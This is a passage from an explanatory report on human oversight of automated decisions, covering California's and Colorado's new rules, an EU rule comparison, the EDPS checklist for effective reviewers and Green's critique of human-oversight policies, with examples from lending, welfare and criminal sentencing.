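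California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already automate these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Consumers will be able to opt out of the automated decision, but a business can usually refuse the opt-out if it lets them appeal afterwards to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result.

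California's rules define human involvement more precisely than Article 22 does. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who always follows the score would not meet the second requirement. But the state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by a federal financial-privacy law, so many bank customers will get little from these rules.

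Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that promised people an appeal against adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027. People who receive an adverse decision will be able to correct wrong data and request meaningful human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". That qualification could matter a lot, because a company that automates to avoid the cost of human decisions can easily argue that human review is too expensive.

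The rules compare like this:

| Rule | Person needed before the decision | Right to contest it afterwards | Continuing oversight | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | No | In force |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | No | Yes | No | Applies from 20 November 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | No | Yes, but not for loans | No | In force |
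| AI Act, Article 14 | Only for remote biometric identification | No | Yes | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| UK Act of 2025 | Mainly for decisions using sensitive data | Yes | No | In force |
| California's rules | If the consumer can and does opt out | Yes, if the business offers this instead of an opt-out | Risk assessments | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | No | Yes, where commercially reasonable | No | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

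### What makes a reviewer effective

A bank could formally meet most of these duties by naming a reviewer who never changes a decision. The EDPS's 2025 paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the job.

Polish job centres failed on several of these. From 2014 to 2019 they used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change a classification, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

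The condition about intentions is the hardest to meet. The EDPS cites an EU study of how 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending used recommendations from an AI system, only one version of which was designed to reduce bias. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first. More time and training would not have fixed that. A loan officer whose bonus depends on avoiding bad debts has a reason to leave a doubtful refusal alone, even with full authority to reverse it.

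In May 2026 the EDPS turned its advice into a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Its main points on authority, time, information and competence are:

- Operators can halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without risking reprisals.
- Each operator has a maximum workload per shift and does no other tasks while reviewing.
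- Reviewers get a plain-language account of the reasons for each decision and can trace it to the underlying grounds.
- Reviewers know the field, have trained on known failures, and sometimes decide cases without the system's help.

Information matters most in the loan case. An employee with unlimited time and full authority would still uphold the refusal if they saw only the score. They need the list of debts behind the score and a way to get the agency to check those debts.

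The checklist also suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, for example 10 percent, including both positive and negative outcomes. Sampling approvals as well as refusals is sensible because applicants don't appeal against loans they should have been refused. A 10 percent sample would limit the harm from a new fault far better than the 1 percent audit discussed earlier, but it would require reviewing ten times as many decisions.

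Some of the EDPS's other suggestions are less convincing. It wants systems to display confidence scores, but models often assign high confidence to wrong outputs. It also suggests reporting override frequency to management as a measure of performance. A low rate could mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive, and staff who know the target can change how often they override to meet it. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had a similar problem when its quality reviewers also produced its official accuracy rate.

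The EDPS describes the list as an aid to reflection, not a formal test of compliance, and has not shown that institutions that satisfy every item catch more errors. It also says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, an organisation should fix the system before using it.

### Green's objection to human-oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes a stronger version of this point. It surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concludes that they have two flaws. The first is that most research suggests people can't provide the oversight the policies expect. The second is that, by assuming people can, the policies make it acceptable to use algorithms that governments should have fixed or rejected.

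Green's clearest example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it held that the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and the court's worries about accuracy remain if it changes some.

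Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people who use a tool. After facial-recognition software led police in Detroit to arrest the wrong man, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. When a tool is wrong that often, whoever decided to buy it deserves more of the blame than the officer who relied on it.

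The evidence since 2022 mostly supports Green's first claim. In the experiments described earlier, people who checked AI agents' work missed a third to more than half of the errors. The second claim is harder to test, because nobody can observe which algorithms governments would have rejected if they hadn't been able to promise human oversight.

### Evidence before adoption

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could make most decisions that follow fixed rules by itself, and too much human involvement might make those decisions worse. An unreliable one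 should have no role in decisions that need a lot of discretion.

If the agency planned to have people oversee the algorithm, it would have to show that they could do so. Green suggests testing this in laboratory experiments, first with ordinary people because they are cheap to recruit, then with the staff who would do the job. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if people proved able to oversee it and it improved their decisions, and would keep monitoring afterwards.

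In the second stage, the agency would publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

The first stage would probably have stopped Michigan's fraud software, because a trial on a few old cases would have exposed its errors. It might not have stopped Robodebt, which officials launched despite legal advice against it. A written justification would have helped only if someone outside the government could have rejected it. The second stage is meant to provide that outside review, but elected bodies can also approve bad systems, especially ones that are supposed to save money.

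The proposal also has practical limits. Trials and public hearings take months, while suppliers may update their software every few weeks, and Green does not specify how large an update would require a new round. The proposal also covers only governments, so a regulator would have to give the approval for a private bank.

### The case for individual review

Testing the scoring method before adoption would not have helped the woman who was refused a loan, because the error is in her record. Somebody has to look at her case to find it. Even a system that is right 99.9 percent of the time makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and each person affected needs an individual remedy.

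Green's evidence also applies less to appeals than to prior approval. He defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. A reviewer at that moment usually sees the same information the software used. On appeal, the affected person can provide new evidence, such as proof that a debt belongs to somebody else, so the reviewer does not have to find the error unaided. Green wants governments to stop treating human oversight as sufficient, but he does not want to abolish it.

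A hearing may be worth having even when it doesn't change the decision, because a person who has lost a benefit or a loan can give their side and get an answer from someone responsible for the decision. The EDPS includes a similar idea in its account of "institutionalised distrust", a set of principles by the legal scholar Johann Laux for designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. One of these principles is that people must be able to challenge institutions in court.

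In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because they may have nothing else to live on. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it let the government stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. The Court weighed how much the person stood to lose, how far an earlier hearing would reduce the risk of error, and how much of a burden it would place on the government. These are roughly the quantities in the earlier formula for choosing between prior approval and later review, except that the Court counted the recipient's loss as well as the agency's. The test applies only to governments, so it would not help someone whose bank had refused them a loan.

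Reviewing individual decisions can still leave the fault that caused them uncorrected. If the credit agency confuses people with similar names, a reviewer can correct one woman's record and approve her loan while the software keeps refusing others. Article 22 gives each of them the right to contest their own refusal, but it does not require the bank to look for the others when one person's challenge succeeds.
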